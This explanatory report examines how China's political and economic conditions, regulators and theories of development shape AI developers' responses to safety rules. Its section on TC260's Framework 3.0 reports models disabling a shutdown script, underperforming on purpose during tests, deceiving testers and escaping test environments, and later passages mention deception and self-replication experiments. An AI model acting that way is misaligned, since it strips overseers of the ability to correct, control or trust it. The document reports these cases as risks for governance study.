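# How China's political and economic conditions shape AI developers' responses to safety regulation

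## AI developers, regulators and safety rules in China

AI safety regulation in China consists of the laws, ministerial rules, technical standards and official guidance that govern how developers build AI models and offer them to the public. Developers here are companies or laboratories that train models themselves, not those that only use them. The first national rules on algorithms took effect in 2022, and more have followed. The government also promotes AI throughout the economy through industrial policy, which uses plans, money, contracts and rules to build up chosen industries. Mint (2026) reports that the government's "AI Plus" plan sets a target of more than 70% penetration by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, for new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

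The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the party-state, set both the rules and the growth targets. The party-state can regulate a developer, invest in it, buy from it or shut its products down. China has major AI developers. Stanford University counted 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States. In mid-2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems on independent tests.

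### The developers

The platform companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu earn most of their money from businesses older than their AI models: online retail and cloud computing at Alibaba, advertising on the video apps Douyin and TikTok at ByteDance, games and the messaging service WeChat at Tencent, and search advertising at Baidu. A model can pay for itself indirectly. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that people who build on Qwen may direct more business to Chinese cloud services. Platform companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals, but they have more to lose, since a dispute with the internet regulator can put a shopping or video business at risk along with the chatbot.

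The best-known start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. They depend on investment and on revenue from apps and access to their models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that text models and general assistants bring in little revenue within China, though video generation is an exception, and that growth now comes from customers abroad. DeepSeek is unusual among these start-ups because it is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. In Graylin's judgement, its valuation is based on its status as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it.

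State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, depend on public funding. They both train and test models, and their reputation comes more from research than from sales.

### The regulators

The main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online information, public opinion, algorithms and data. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on planned talks about AI safety between the American and Chinese governments. The CAC's first concern is therefore to keep AI output within the party's information controls. Its main tool is filing, a process of assessment and registration that public AI services with influence on opinion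 must complete before launch.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and turns broad aims into documents that companies can test their products against. Developers contribute to this work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of the committee's 2025 safety framework.

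The ministries have other priorities:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants a strong domestic industry and helps to write its technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment and computing infrastructure and wants AI in wide use.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and promotes innovation.
- The Ministry of Commerce decides which technologies may leave the country.

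In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest models. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the purpose was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export list these technologies would join as mainly a source of leverage, in recent years, over countries that depend on Chinese technology, though both accounts could well be true.

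Local governments court AI companies, and their cyberspace offices do much of the enforcement. Graylin reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, so local officials have reason to protect a promising company but also to act quickly when a company causes a scandal.

Asia Society concludes that none of these bodies combines skill in evaluating the most capable models with authority over all the fields those models affect. Developers know which regulator handles politically careless chatbot output, but it is much less clear which would handle a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks.

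### Binding rules and guidance

Six measures form the core of the binding law. Mint and a law-firm review of 2025 on Mondaq describe most of them. In order of taking effect, they are:

- Recommendation algorithms (March 2022): providers must publish the basic principles, purpose and workings of the algorithms that choose what users see.
- Deep synthesis (January 2023): the rules cover artificial voices, faces and similar generated or altered media.
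- Generative AI (August 2023): providers of public services must meet requirements on training data, personal information, content and security.
- Labelling (September 2025): AI-generated material must carry a label that users can see and a second one in the file's metadata.
- Amended Cybersecurity Law (passed in October 2025, in force since January 2026): a new article commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen ethics guidelines and risk monitoring.
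- Companion AI rules (July 2026): the measures govern services that imitate a human personality and hold continuing conversations with users.

The Cybersecurity Law imposes the least on developers. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based safety research group Concordia AI, explains that the law's new Article 20 is in a chapter on what the state will do and creates no new obligations for companies. Fines under the other rules can be small. A provider that refuses to publish its algorithm's principles risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the Mondaq review reported no known case of a regulator imposing it. An order to suspend a service is a far greater threat to a company that depends on that service.

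According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the Commerce Ministry has also required developers since 16 October 2026 to register certain technology transfers before sending the technology abroad, but the export controls themselves were published only as a draft, with comments due by 15 November.

Press reports sometimes blur the difference between guidance and law. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* presents it as rules that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* calls it guidelines. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is still being drafted.

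The most important guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024. The current edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society, and pairs them with countermeasures. The loss-of-control risks it lists include models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface adds a concern that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate.

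The same safety document also serves China's industrial policy and its rivalry with the United States. It makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, and it lists other countries' export controls as a security risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

Framework 3.0 imposes no duties. In a state television interview that the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 published as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, and said that a company which follows it may win more trust from users. Developers also have reason to read it closely because TC260's guidance tends to develop into firmer requirements. Sheehan and Singer found that four months after the first edition, the committee had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out,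 and that ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. A developer that ignores the framework may therefore be unprepared if a binding version comes soon and is just as strict.

### Content safety and frontier safety

"Safety" covers two aims in these documents. Content safety means keeping a model from producing banned or harmful output. This includes political output that endangers nobody's life, such as a forbidden account of party history. Frontier safety means preventing large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model that handles every political question as the censors wish may still be able to plan an attack on a power grid.

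China's binding AI rules mostly pursue content safety. Sheehan and Singer judge that the rules have been driven mainly by control of politically sensitive material, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers there generally treated safety as a compliance obligation and gave little priority to the risk of losing control over AI. This evidence comes from conversations at one conference, which can miss what companies do quietly. Headlines in the 2026 briefs listed on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and curbs on offensive cyber use of Kimi.

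China's content controls overlap somewhat with frontier AI safety. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to handling emergencies in AI services, which covers content, data leaks and attacks on the service. Its examples of harmful content include a model that shares hacking techniques, which is also a frontier safety concern. Concordia AI notes that the guide does not cover loss of control at all.

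Official attention to frontier risks is growing. *AI Safety in China #26*, by Concordia AI, reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, which had initially focused on content and resistance to attack. The draft export controls go further and would ban the export of AI systems with high success rates at escaping test environments, copying themselves or evading cyber defences, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The talk *AI Policy in China* points out that regulators could also use the existing algorithm registry and safety self-assessments to address frontier risks if they became worried enough.

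China's AI rules currently have a gap in coverage as well as in emphasis. A 2025 *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, summarised by Concordia AI, describes the rules as aimed at companies that provide AI services, with exemptions for research and open model releases. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. A developer's compliance with the content rules is therefore weak evidence about how it handles frontier risks.

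### What developers do about rules

A developer's response to a rule can take several forms, and one case may show more than one of them.

The simplest response is to comply. Within a week of the October 2026 announcement on exports, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration, according to a social media account linked to state television and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Its operators had an interest in showing that business could go on as usual. The account also said that government departments had been working on the list since the first half of the year and had taken comments from industry, which gave companies an earlier chance to bargain. It did not say what the companies asked for or what they got.

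Developers can also publish what they know about a model's risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports experiments on deception, self-replication and agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. None of the rules listed above requires such tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of safety commitments, which no rule required them to do.

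In 2023, many companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its generative AI rules. They released several major products after the rules took effect in August. Mint cites Matt Sheehan as saying that some companies turned away from generative AI altogether.

Evasion is harder to observe because only failed attempts are on record. In July 2024, the cyberspace office in Chongqing ordered at least two websites to stop offering generative AI without a security assessment or filing, Mondaq reports. Finally, companies can withdraw a product or part of it from the market. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 agents that broke the rules. The city's cyberspace office directed the removals, so the figure reflects official pressure at least as much as the companies' own decisions.

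### Condition, incentive, response

China's political economy (how political power and economic interests shape each other) explains such behaviour only if a condition, such as state ownership or weak domestic sales, changes what a developer stands to gain or lose, and that incentive changes how the developer responds to a rule. For example, start-ups earn little from text models in China, so foreign customers are valuable to them, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have a strong reason to complete the export registration at once. This is a plausible explanation, but registration was compulsory, and a company with ample domestic sales might have registered just as quickly.

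Testimony from the companies has a similar weakness. Several people at Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on chip sales leave them less computing power for safety tests, so laboratories short of resources are more likely to test less thoroughly. They may be right, but they also have an interest in making this argument because they want the chips.

Political and economic conditions also shape the rules themselves. If officials soften a draft when growth slows, developers will comply more readily with the final text, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the industry has become more obedient. Researchers therefore need to establish in each case whether the developer would have acted differently under the same rule but different political or economic conditions.

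## What theories of development and political change predict

A theory of political change would be useful here if it helped predict how the same developer would behave in a richer China, or in one with different institutions. The best known is modernization theory, a family of theories holding that economic development makes democracy more likely to arise or last. China is an awkward case for it because one party still governs even though the country is close to high-income status. Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* reports that the World Bank put China's national income for 2025 at $14,230 per person. That is about 1% below the bank's threshold for high-income countries.

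### Modernization theory and its critics

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the modern version of the theory in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), which defines democracy as a system with regular, constitutional opportunities to replace the people in office. Lipset sorted countries into more and less democratic groups, treating Latin America separately from Europe and the English-speaking world, and compared the groups' averages. Among European and English-speaking countries, the more democratic group had an average income of $695 per person, against $308 in the less democratic group, and one motor vehicle for every 17 people, against one for every 143. The more democratic Latin American countries also had higher incomes, but the gap was much smaller, at $171 against $119.

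Lipset argued that wealth and education together make democracy more likely. Where few people live in real poverty, more citizens can take part in politics and resist demagogues, and schooling makes people more tolerant of their opponents. These conditions do not guarantee democracy, since Germany was industrial and well educated and still fell to dictatorship. Lipset noted in a footnote that schools can also teach subordination. He therefore urged caution about expecting democracy in the Soviet Union just because education was spreading fast there, and the same caution applies to China.

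Averages like these fit two explanations. Dictatorships may become democracies as they grow rich. Or democracies may arise at any level of income, after a lost war or a dictator's death, but survive only in rich countries, so that rich democracies accumulate over time. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) tried to distinguish between the two using data on 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990.

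Democracies were much more likely to survive in richer countries. Where income was below $1,000 a head (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power), a democracy had a 12.5% chance of collapsing in any one year, and so an expected life of eight years. No democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income was $6,055 a head.

Income predicted the end of dictatorships much less well. Their yearly chance of giving way to democracy rose to 6.4% at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, then fell to 3.3% above $7,000, though this last figure depends on a single transition in 30 country-years. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships in the data grew steadily for long enough to become well-off, and those that fell did so at widely varying incomes. Przeworski and Limongi also warn against inferring causes from single cases. A dictatorship with a 2% risk of falling each year,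 for reasons unconnected with growth, has about a 50% chance of falling within 34 years. If the country happens to have grown rich in that time, people will wrongly attribute the fall to growth.

As long as rich democracies very rarely become dictatorships, nearly all rich countries will end up democratic, whether or not growth helps to topple dictators. If *p* is the yearly probability that a dictatorship becomes a democracy, and *q* is the yearly probability of the reverse, the long-run share of democracies is *p* / (*p* + *q*). For countries above $5,000, Przeworski and Limongi's figures are 0.0571 for *p* and 0.0023 for *q*, which gives 96%. Doubling *p* would raise the share only to 98%, and halving it would lower the share only to about 93%.

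Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that the choice of period had produced this result. Many countries had grown rich and become democracies before 1950, so a study that begins in that year leaves out the transitions the theory is meant to explain. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of the debate, reports that income predicts transitions to democracy when the data go back to the mid-nineteenth century. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, confirmed this with data from the early nineteenth century onwards, but found that the effect weakened after the Second World War. Between 1850 and 1940, at least 86% of countries with incomes above $4,000 (in 1996 dollars) were democratic. After the war, the share reached 80% only at about $10,000. Boix argues that great powers support friendly governments,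 democratic or not, so countries with the same income can have different regimes in different eras.

The economists Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, objected to comparing one country with another at all. The United States is richer than Colombia and also more democratic, but some older difference between them, such as the way Europeans colonised each, may have caused both. Their remedy was to add country fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate baseline for each country. It shifts the question from whether rich countries are more democratic than poor ones to whether a country is more democratic than usual, by its own standards, when it is richer than usual by its own standards. Whatever stays constant in a country throughout the period, such as its geography or its colonial past, drops out of the comparison. In outline, their equation is:

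*democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log of income five years ago + year effect + country effect + error*

Here γ measures the effect of income, and the year effect accounts for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. Acemoglu and colleagues scored democracy from 0 to 1 in 150 countries, at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Without the country effects, γ was 0.072. This is a modest effect, since 10% more income was associated with a rise of less than 0.007 in the democracy score, while the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5. With the country effects, γ fell to 0.010 with a standard error of 0.035, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

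They then used past savings rates and trading partners' incomes to isolate changes in income that should have no direct link to democracy, and again found no effect. They explain the pattern across countries by arguing that societies set off on different paths at critical moments over the past 500 years, some towards both prosperity and democracy and others towards neither. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), a companion paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, separated the creation of democracies from their survival and found that income affected neither, which would remove even the link between income and survival that Przeworski and Limongi had kept. *Will a wealthier China democratize?* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered "Maybe not" when an early version of the research appeared.

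Income and institutions change slowly, so using fixed effects to subtract each country's baseline discards much of the evidence and, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, may worsen measurement error. A Kiel Institute working paper, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that their method was bound to yield insignificant results and that a small change to it restores a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect differs between former colonies and other countries, which a single worldwide estimate would hide.

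Treisman offers the most useful reconciliation because his analysis keeps the fixed effects and changes only the length of time. Over a single year, a tenfold difference in income hardly alters an authoritarian state's chance of adopting at least minimally competitive elections. Over 20 years, it raises that chance by 69 percentage points, but raises the chance of full liberal democracy by only 23 points. Treisman argues that development predisposes a state to democratize but that the change needs a trigger, usually a new leader, and that rulers who survive their early years become harder to dislodge. In 2016, China's income was still in a range where authoritarian government is common. Every country that has gone above about $25,000 per person has been a democracy, a dictatorship with enormous oil revenues, or Singapore.

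On Treisman's account, more economic growth under Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, could change little for years and then matter a great deal when a successor takes over. Chinese AI rules change within months, so even the best-supported version of modernization theory is almost no help in predicting how a developer will treat next year's rules.

### From regimes to companies

These studies have a larger gap than the difference in timing, because they measure elections, political rights and the survival of governments, not what companies do. Linking national income to a developer's conduct takes at least three more steps. Higher income must first strengthen independent courts, a free press and organised citizens. These must then expose developers to lawsuits and reputational damage. Finally, developers must respond to these risks by testing more, publishing more or holding back dangerous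 products.

In China the chain is weakest at the start, because the party still supervises the courts, licenses the press and restricts independent associations after decades of fast growth. In the milk scandal of 2008, for example, the company Sanlu sold infant formula containing the industrial chemical melamine, which the dairy industry used to make watered-down milk pass protein tests. A Shanghai newspaper eventually named Sanlu, so the press partly played the role the theory predicts, but only after months of complaints and after the Beijing Olympics had ended. The victims' families could not stay organised. Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, brought other families together to seek compensation, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

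Shanghai and Shenzhen have been rich by most standards for years, as Hindustan Times notes, and the leading AI developers have their headquarters there and in Beijing and Hangzhou. If income were enough to produce independent courts and newspapers, these companies would already face them. Instead, they answer to the same party institutions as companies in the poorest provinces. Richer cities may well have more competent judges and better-informed customers, but that is a much smaller change than the theory requires.

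The second step, from institutions to liability and reputation, partly holds in China. Chinese courts hear cases against AI companies. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an image generator liable for pictures that copied Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, which is unlikely to change how anyone trains a model. Copyright judgments are also weak evidence of how a court would treat a claim that embarrassed the government.

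Reputation matters more, but its audience is unusual. For content safety, the CAC's opinion matters most, because the regulator can stop a launch. Customers abroad matter too, and start-ups such as MiniMax and Moonshot depend on them for growth. A foreign bank that refuses to use an untested model puts pressure on a Chinese developer even if Chinese courts don't change. If the developers that sell most abroad prove the most careful about frontier risks, the cause might be their customers' institutions rather than China's own development.

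The last step is doubtful in any country. Liability encourages care when victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay for it. A large-scale cyberattack using an open-weight model might meet neither condition, since the developer may not know who downloaded the model and cannot pay more than it owns. Wealth and democracy do not guarantee strict regulation either. The United States is far richer than China and has independent courts, but Mint notes that its main federal framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, while China has binding national rules specifically for AI.

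A government can also put pressure on companies directly, without the intermediate steps in the chain, which is one reason to be cautious about crediting rising incomes with making Chinese coal mines safer. One mechanism in the modernization literature suggests that companies may bargain with the government rather than obey it. Boix argues that as wealth shifts from land to mobile capital, owners can threaten to leave, which limits what a government can take from them. An AI developer's main assets, its staff and its model weights, are easy to move in principle. The export registration that began in October 2026 and the draft controls on large models weaken the threat to leave by making it harder to take the technology abroad.

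### The developmental state

Two other bodies of theory focus more directly on companies. One concerns the developmental state, which steers private firms towards national growth goals by rewarding performance. Chalmers Johnson introduced the idea in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The ministry's officials picked industries to build up and used loans, licences and access to foreign currency to steer the companies in them. They often used "administrative guidance", which meant making requests with little or no legal force. Companies usually complied because they would need the ministry's help again.

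In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Peter Evans asked why industrial policies work in some countries and turn into favours for friends in others. Comparing the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea, Evans concluded that officials need close ties to companies, so that they know what is feasible, and enough independence to withdraw support from companies that fail. These two requirements are in tension. Evans also expected success to undermine the arrangement, because companies need the state less as they grow stronger.

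This theory fits much of what Chinese developers face. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework resembles administrative guidance. It is not binding, but a developer that hopes for public contracts or fears a binding version has reason to follow it. The theory also predicts which safety rules will hold. Officials reward what they measure, so if they count the spread of AI devices and agents, as the AI Plus targets require, developers will readily accept safety rules that do not affect deployment and will expect relief from rules that slow it. Frontier safety would benefit from this system only if officials also counted the results of dangerous-capability tests or the number of serious incidents.

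China departs from Johnson's model, in which Japan's ministry promoted the same industries it supervised, so its guidance and rewards encouraged roughly the same behaviour. In China the CAC controls public launches, so a developer can exceed every growth target and still lose its app over a forbidden political answer. Evans's point about strong companies suggests that DeepSeek would defer to the state more than Alibaba and Tencent, which have large revenues of their own, because DeepSeek's valuation, in Graylin's judgement, rests partly on the expectation of state support. But Alibaba and Tencent also have more businesses that the state can damage, which could cancel out the difference.

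### Fragmented authoritarianism

*Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy decisions, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam, found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. Many of these bodies held the same official rank, so they could not give each other orders. A policy moved forward only when enough of them agreed, and each could demand something in return or carry out its part slowly. Later writers use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for this view that policy emerges from bargaining among ministries, localities and firms under one-party rule.

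Andrew Mertha's *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) added journalists, environmental groups and officials from minor agencies to the actors thought to influence Chinese policy. In disputes over dams in south-west China, they sometimes influenced the outcome by finding allies inside the state and presenting their case in terms that officials could accept. At Dujiangyan, the site of an ancient irrigation system, opponents from the local heritage and irrigation authorities helped to stop a dam in 2003. At Pubugou, large protests in 2004 by farmers who had no sponsor inside the bureaucracy delayed construction, but the government went on to build the dam.

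An AI developer that dislikes a CAC rule therefore has reason to seek a sponsor elsewhere in government, such as the industry ministry or a city government that wants its tax revenue. It can keep seeking support after the rule takes effect, because local offices decide how strictly to enforce it. No single body is clearly in charge of frontier safety, so a developer could find several agencies to consult but none with the power to make it comply. Mertha's cases suggest that safety researchers might do better with a ministry that has its own reason to care about, say, cyberattacks than with a public campaign.

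Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the China of the 1980s. Xi has since concentrated power, moving decisions from ordinary state and party bodies to working groups under closer personal control. On matters the top leaders care about, such as political content or dependence on American chips, agencies may have little left to bargain over. Their theory should fit best on technical questions that the top leaders have not yet taken up.

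Both theories of the state predict that companies will bargain, so a developer winning a softer rule does not show which theory is right. Who wins concessions is more informative. The developmental-state view is supported if they go to the developers doing most for national targets, wherever they are based, while fragmented authoritarianism is supported if they depend on which ministry or city backs a company, even a mediocre one. A researcher with access to enforcement records could test this fairly by comparing similar developers in different cities under the same national rule.

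None of these theorists wrote about AI developers, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. The entries for modernization theory also assume the three additional steps from income to conduct.

| Theory | Compliance | Bargaining | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernization theory | Improves as courts, press and organised citizens grow stronger; changes little while they remain weak | Takes place largely in public, through lawsuits, elected bodies and the media | Goes to the public, because customers, journalists and judges can punish concealment |
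| Developmental state | High, even with non-binding guidance, where the developer needs state money, contracts or licences; weaker where it does not | Takes place in private while officials draft the rule; concessions favour companies that serve growth goals | Goes to officials in return for support; the public learns little |
| Fragmented authoritarianism | Varies between cities and between ministries' rules; strict where the top leaders take an interest | Continues after the rule takes effect; concessions favour companies with a strong ministry or city behind them | Is selective, with each agency receiving what helps the developer's case there |

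### Barnard's forecast of Chinese AI

Nathan Barnard's *China-AI forecasts* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the link between development and institutions to predict the course of Chinese AI. It considers whether China could compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Barnard thought it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge companies in the United States and allied countries without significant political reform, and thought such reform very unlikely during Xi's lifetime. Barnard thought China would probably need reforms to strengthen the rule of law, but would not strictly need democracy.

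A rich China could probably compete for leadership in AI, so Barnard asked whether China would become rich. Most countries that have reached middle income have stayed there. Apart from oil producers, Barnard counted only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong as having risen from low to high income in 70 years. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand remains in World Bank’s upper-middle-income category* gives a higher count from the World Bank, in which 34 countries have reached high income since 1990 while more than 100 remain at middle income. The counts differ largely because the World Bank's includes countries that started from middle income, as China now would.

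Barnard attributed the difficulty to a change in how countries grow as they develop. A poor country can grow by moving people into cities and building factories that use established technology. It can do so even while well-connected families control the best markets. Later growth depends on new companies that develop technology near the frontier and displace old ones, and political protection does more damage at this stage. Barnard pointed to Chinese state firms that keep surplus workers to avoid unrest, and to the punishment of business leaders who become too successful, mainly Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Barnard wrote that Ma was arrested, but the authorities never announced an arrest. Ma largely disappeared from public view after regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate in 2020.

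The forecast also relied on a base rate. Of 53 rich countries and territories, excluding oil states and microstates, only Singapore and Hong Kong were not democracies, and all 53 had rule by law and low corruption. Just under 4% of these rich places were authoritarian, but this doesn't show that an authoritarian country is unlikely to become rich. The forecast needs the share of authoritarian middle-income countries that go on to become rich.

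The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose ten dictatorships grow rich and all become democracies 20 years later. A count taken after that would find no rich dictatorships, even though all ten grew rich under dictatorship. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies in rich countries hardly ever collapse and therefore accumulate, which makes this a practical concern. One reader of Barnard's post made much the same objection and suggested a comparison with rich countries as they were when they got rich. The rule-of-law version of the base rate is harder to dismiss because, as Barnard notes, Singapore and Hong Kong were already governed by law when they were poorer, but two small trading cities are weak evidence about a country of 1.4 billion people.

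Events have also weakened the argument based on national income. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's income per head would need to grow by only 2.3% in 2026 to cross the World Bank's high-income threshold. Sun Xuegong, an economist at an institute under China's planning agency, expects the country to cross it within one or two years, according to NDTV Profit's *China Is About To Get A 'High-Income' Economy Tag*. The threshold is far below income per head in the United States, which was $88,810, and China may still stall well short of that level. Even so, China has nearly left the middle-income group without the reforms that Barnard expected it to need.

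Another reader, replying to Barnard, objected to using a national average at all. China's high-technology industry is concentrated in eight coastal provinces and municipalities, which have about 480 million people and produce half of the country's output. Their output per head was about $18,000, close to that of the poorer high-income countries of eastern Europe. A developer in Hangzhou recruits from the coast's universities and sells to its companies, so rural incomes in the interior are a poor guide to whether it can train a good model. The income gap within China remains wide, with NDTV Profit reporting a median disposable income of 51,115 yuan in towns and cities and 20,711 yuan in the countryside.

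A large, well-educated region does seem able to support a frontier industry in a country that is much poorer on average. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to how companies are governed, because a province can be as rich as Latvia without having similar courts. The national political system therefore matters more than the coast's wealth in shaping how a developer responds to regulation.

By late 2026 Chinese models were much stronger than Barnard's forecast implied. Mint reports that Stanford University considered the performance gap with the United States to have "effectively closed", and that in July the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put Chinese models only months behind. But Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, points out that broad measures of capability have consistently shown Chinese models behind over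 the past year. The gap Qian describes is also a matter of months, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a few months matter.

Barnard did not define what counts as a meaningful challenge, so the forecast is hard to judge. If it means taking the lead, the forecast has held, because no Chinese developer has led for any sustained period. But a rival a few months behind would ordinarily count as a serious challenge, and China produced several without reforming its courts. The claim that near-frontier AI requires the rule of law is therefore wrong. A defender of the forecast could reply that Chinese developers are still following, since they learn from American models and published methods, and that Barnard expected China to manage this kind of catch-up growth. That argument would be settled only if Chinese developers held the lead for a long time.

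The remaining gap does not show that the theory is right either. Qian attributes it largely to shortages of advanced chips and memory, which also make it harder to attract researchers, and to salaries about one-eighth of those in American laboratories. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. American export controls cause much of the chip shortage, and they would restrict supply just as much if Chinese judges were fully independent.

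The forecast was about what Chinese developers could build, so its failure is not evidence about whether they obey rules. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 while following every CAC requirement or while evading several of them. Jack Ma's case is more relevant to obedience than the base rates are. If founders who become too independent can lose control of their companies, the head of a successful AI developer has good reason to stay close to officials and keep any dispute over a rule private, however good the company's models are.

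## How growth, rivalry and industrial policy have moved Chinese AI rules since 2017

In 2017, local governments were courting technology companies with subsidies and research parks. By late 2020, regulators were tightening control over these companies, and Jack Ma fell from favour. In 2023, the CAC softened its generative AI rules after companies and scholars objected. A developer deciding whether to comply, bargain or wait therefore has to guess how long the current policy will last.

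In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, published a history of the swings in China's AI regulation. It argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they think the country is strong in AI and the economy can absorb some disruption, and relax it when they think China is behind and growth is weak.

### The four eras

| Era | Economic indicators | Lead agency | Main AI policy |
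|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year; 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016 | Ministry of Science and Technology | National AI development plan |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Catch-up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | CAC and the planning agency | Generative AI rules |
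| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost 50% in a year in early 2025 | Still unclear in mid-2025 | Labelling rules |

The 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials had already been setting up hundreds of government venture funds a year, and the plan directed this funding system towards AI. Leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as face and speech recognition, and believed that China had to catch up before it could adopt strict rules. The CAC played only a marginal part.

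By 2020 Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up. Regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The CAC took charge of AI and wrote its first two sets of rules. Platforms responded by letting users switch off recommendations, but the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. The rules also gave the CAC an algorithm registry and practice in examining AI products, both of which it used when chatbots arrived.

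OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 soon made it obvious that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The US had restricted chip sales to China the month before, the property market was failing, and crowds were protesting against Covid lockdowns. The CAC still produced a very strict draft on generative AI in April 2023, but the final version in July was milder. The planning agency was the second of seven bodies to sign it, after the CAC. Signature order is a rough measure of influence in Chinese government, so this suggested that the economic planners had become more influential. The government also put off plans for a comprehensive AI law.

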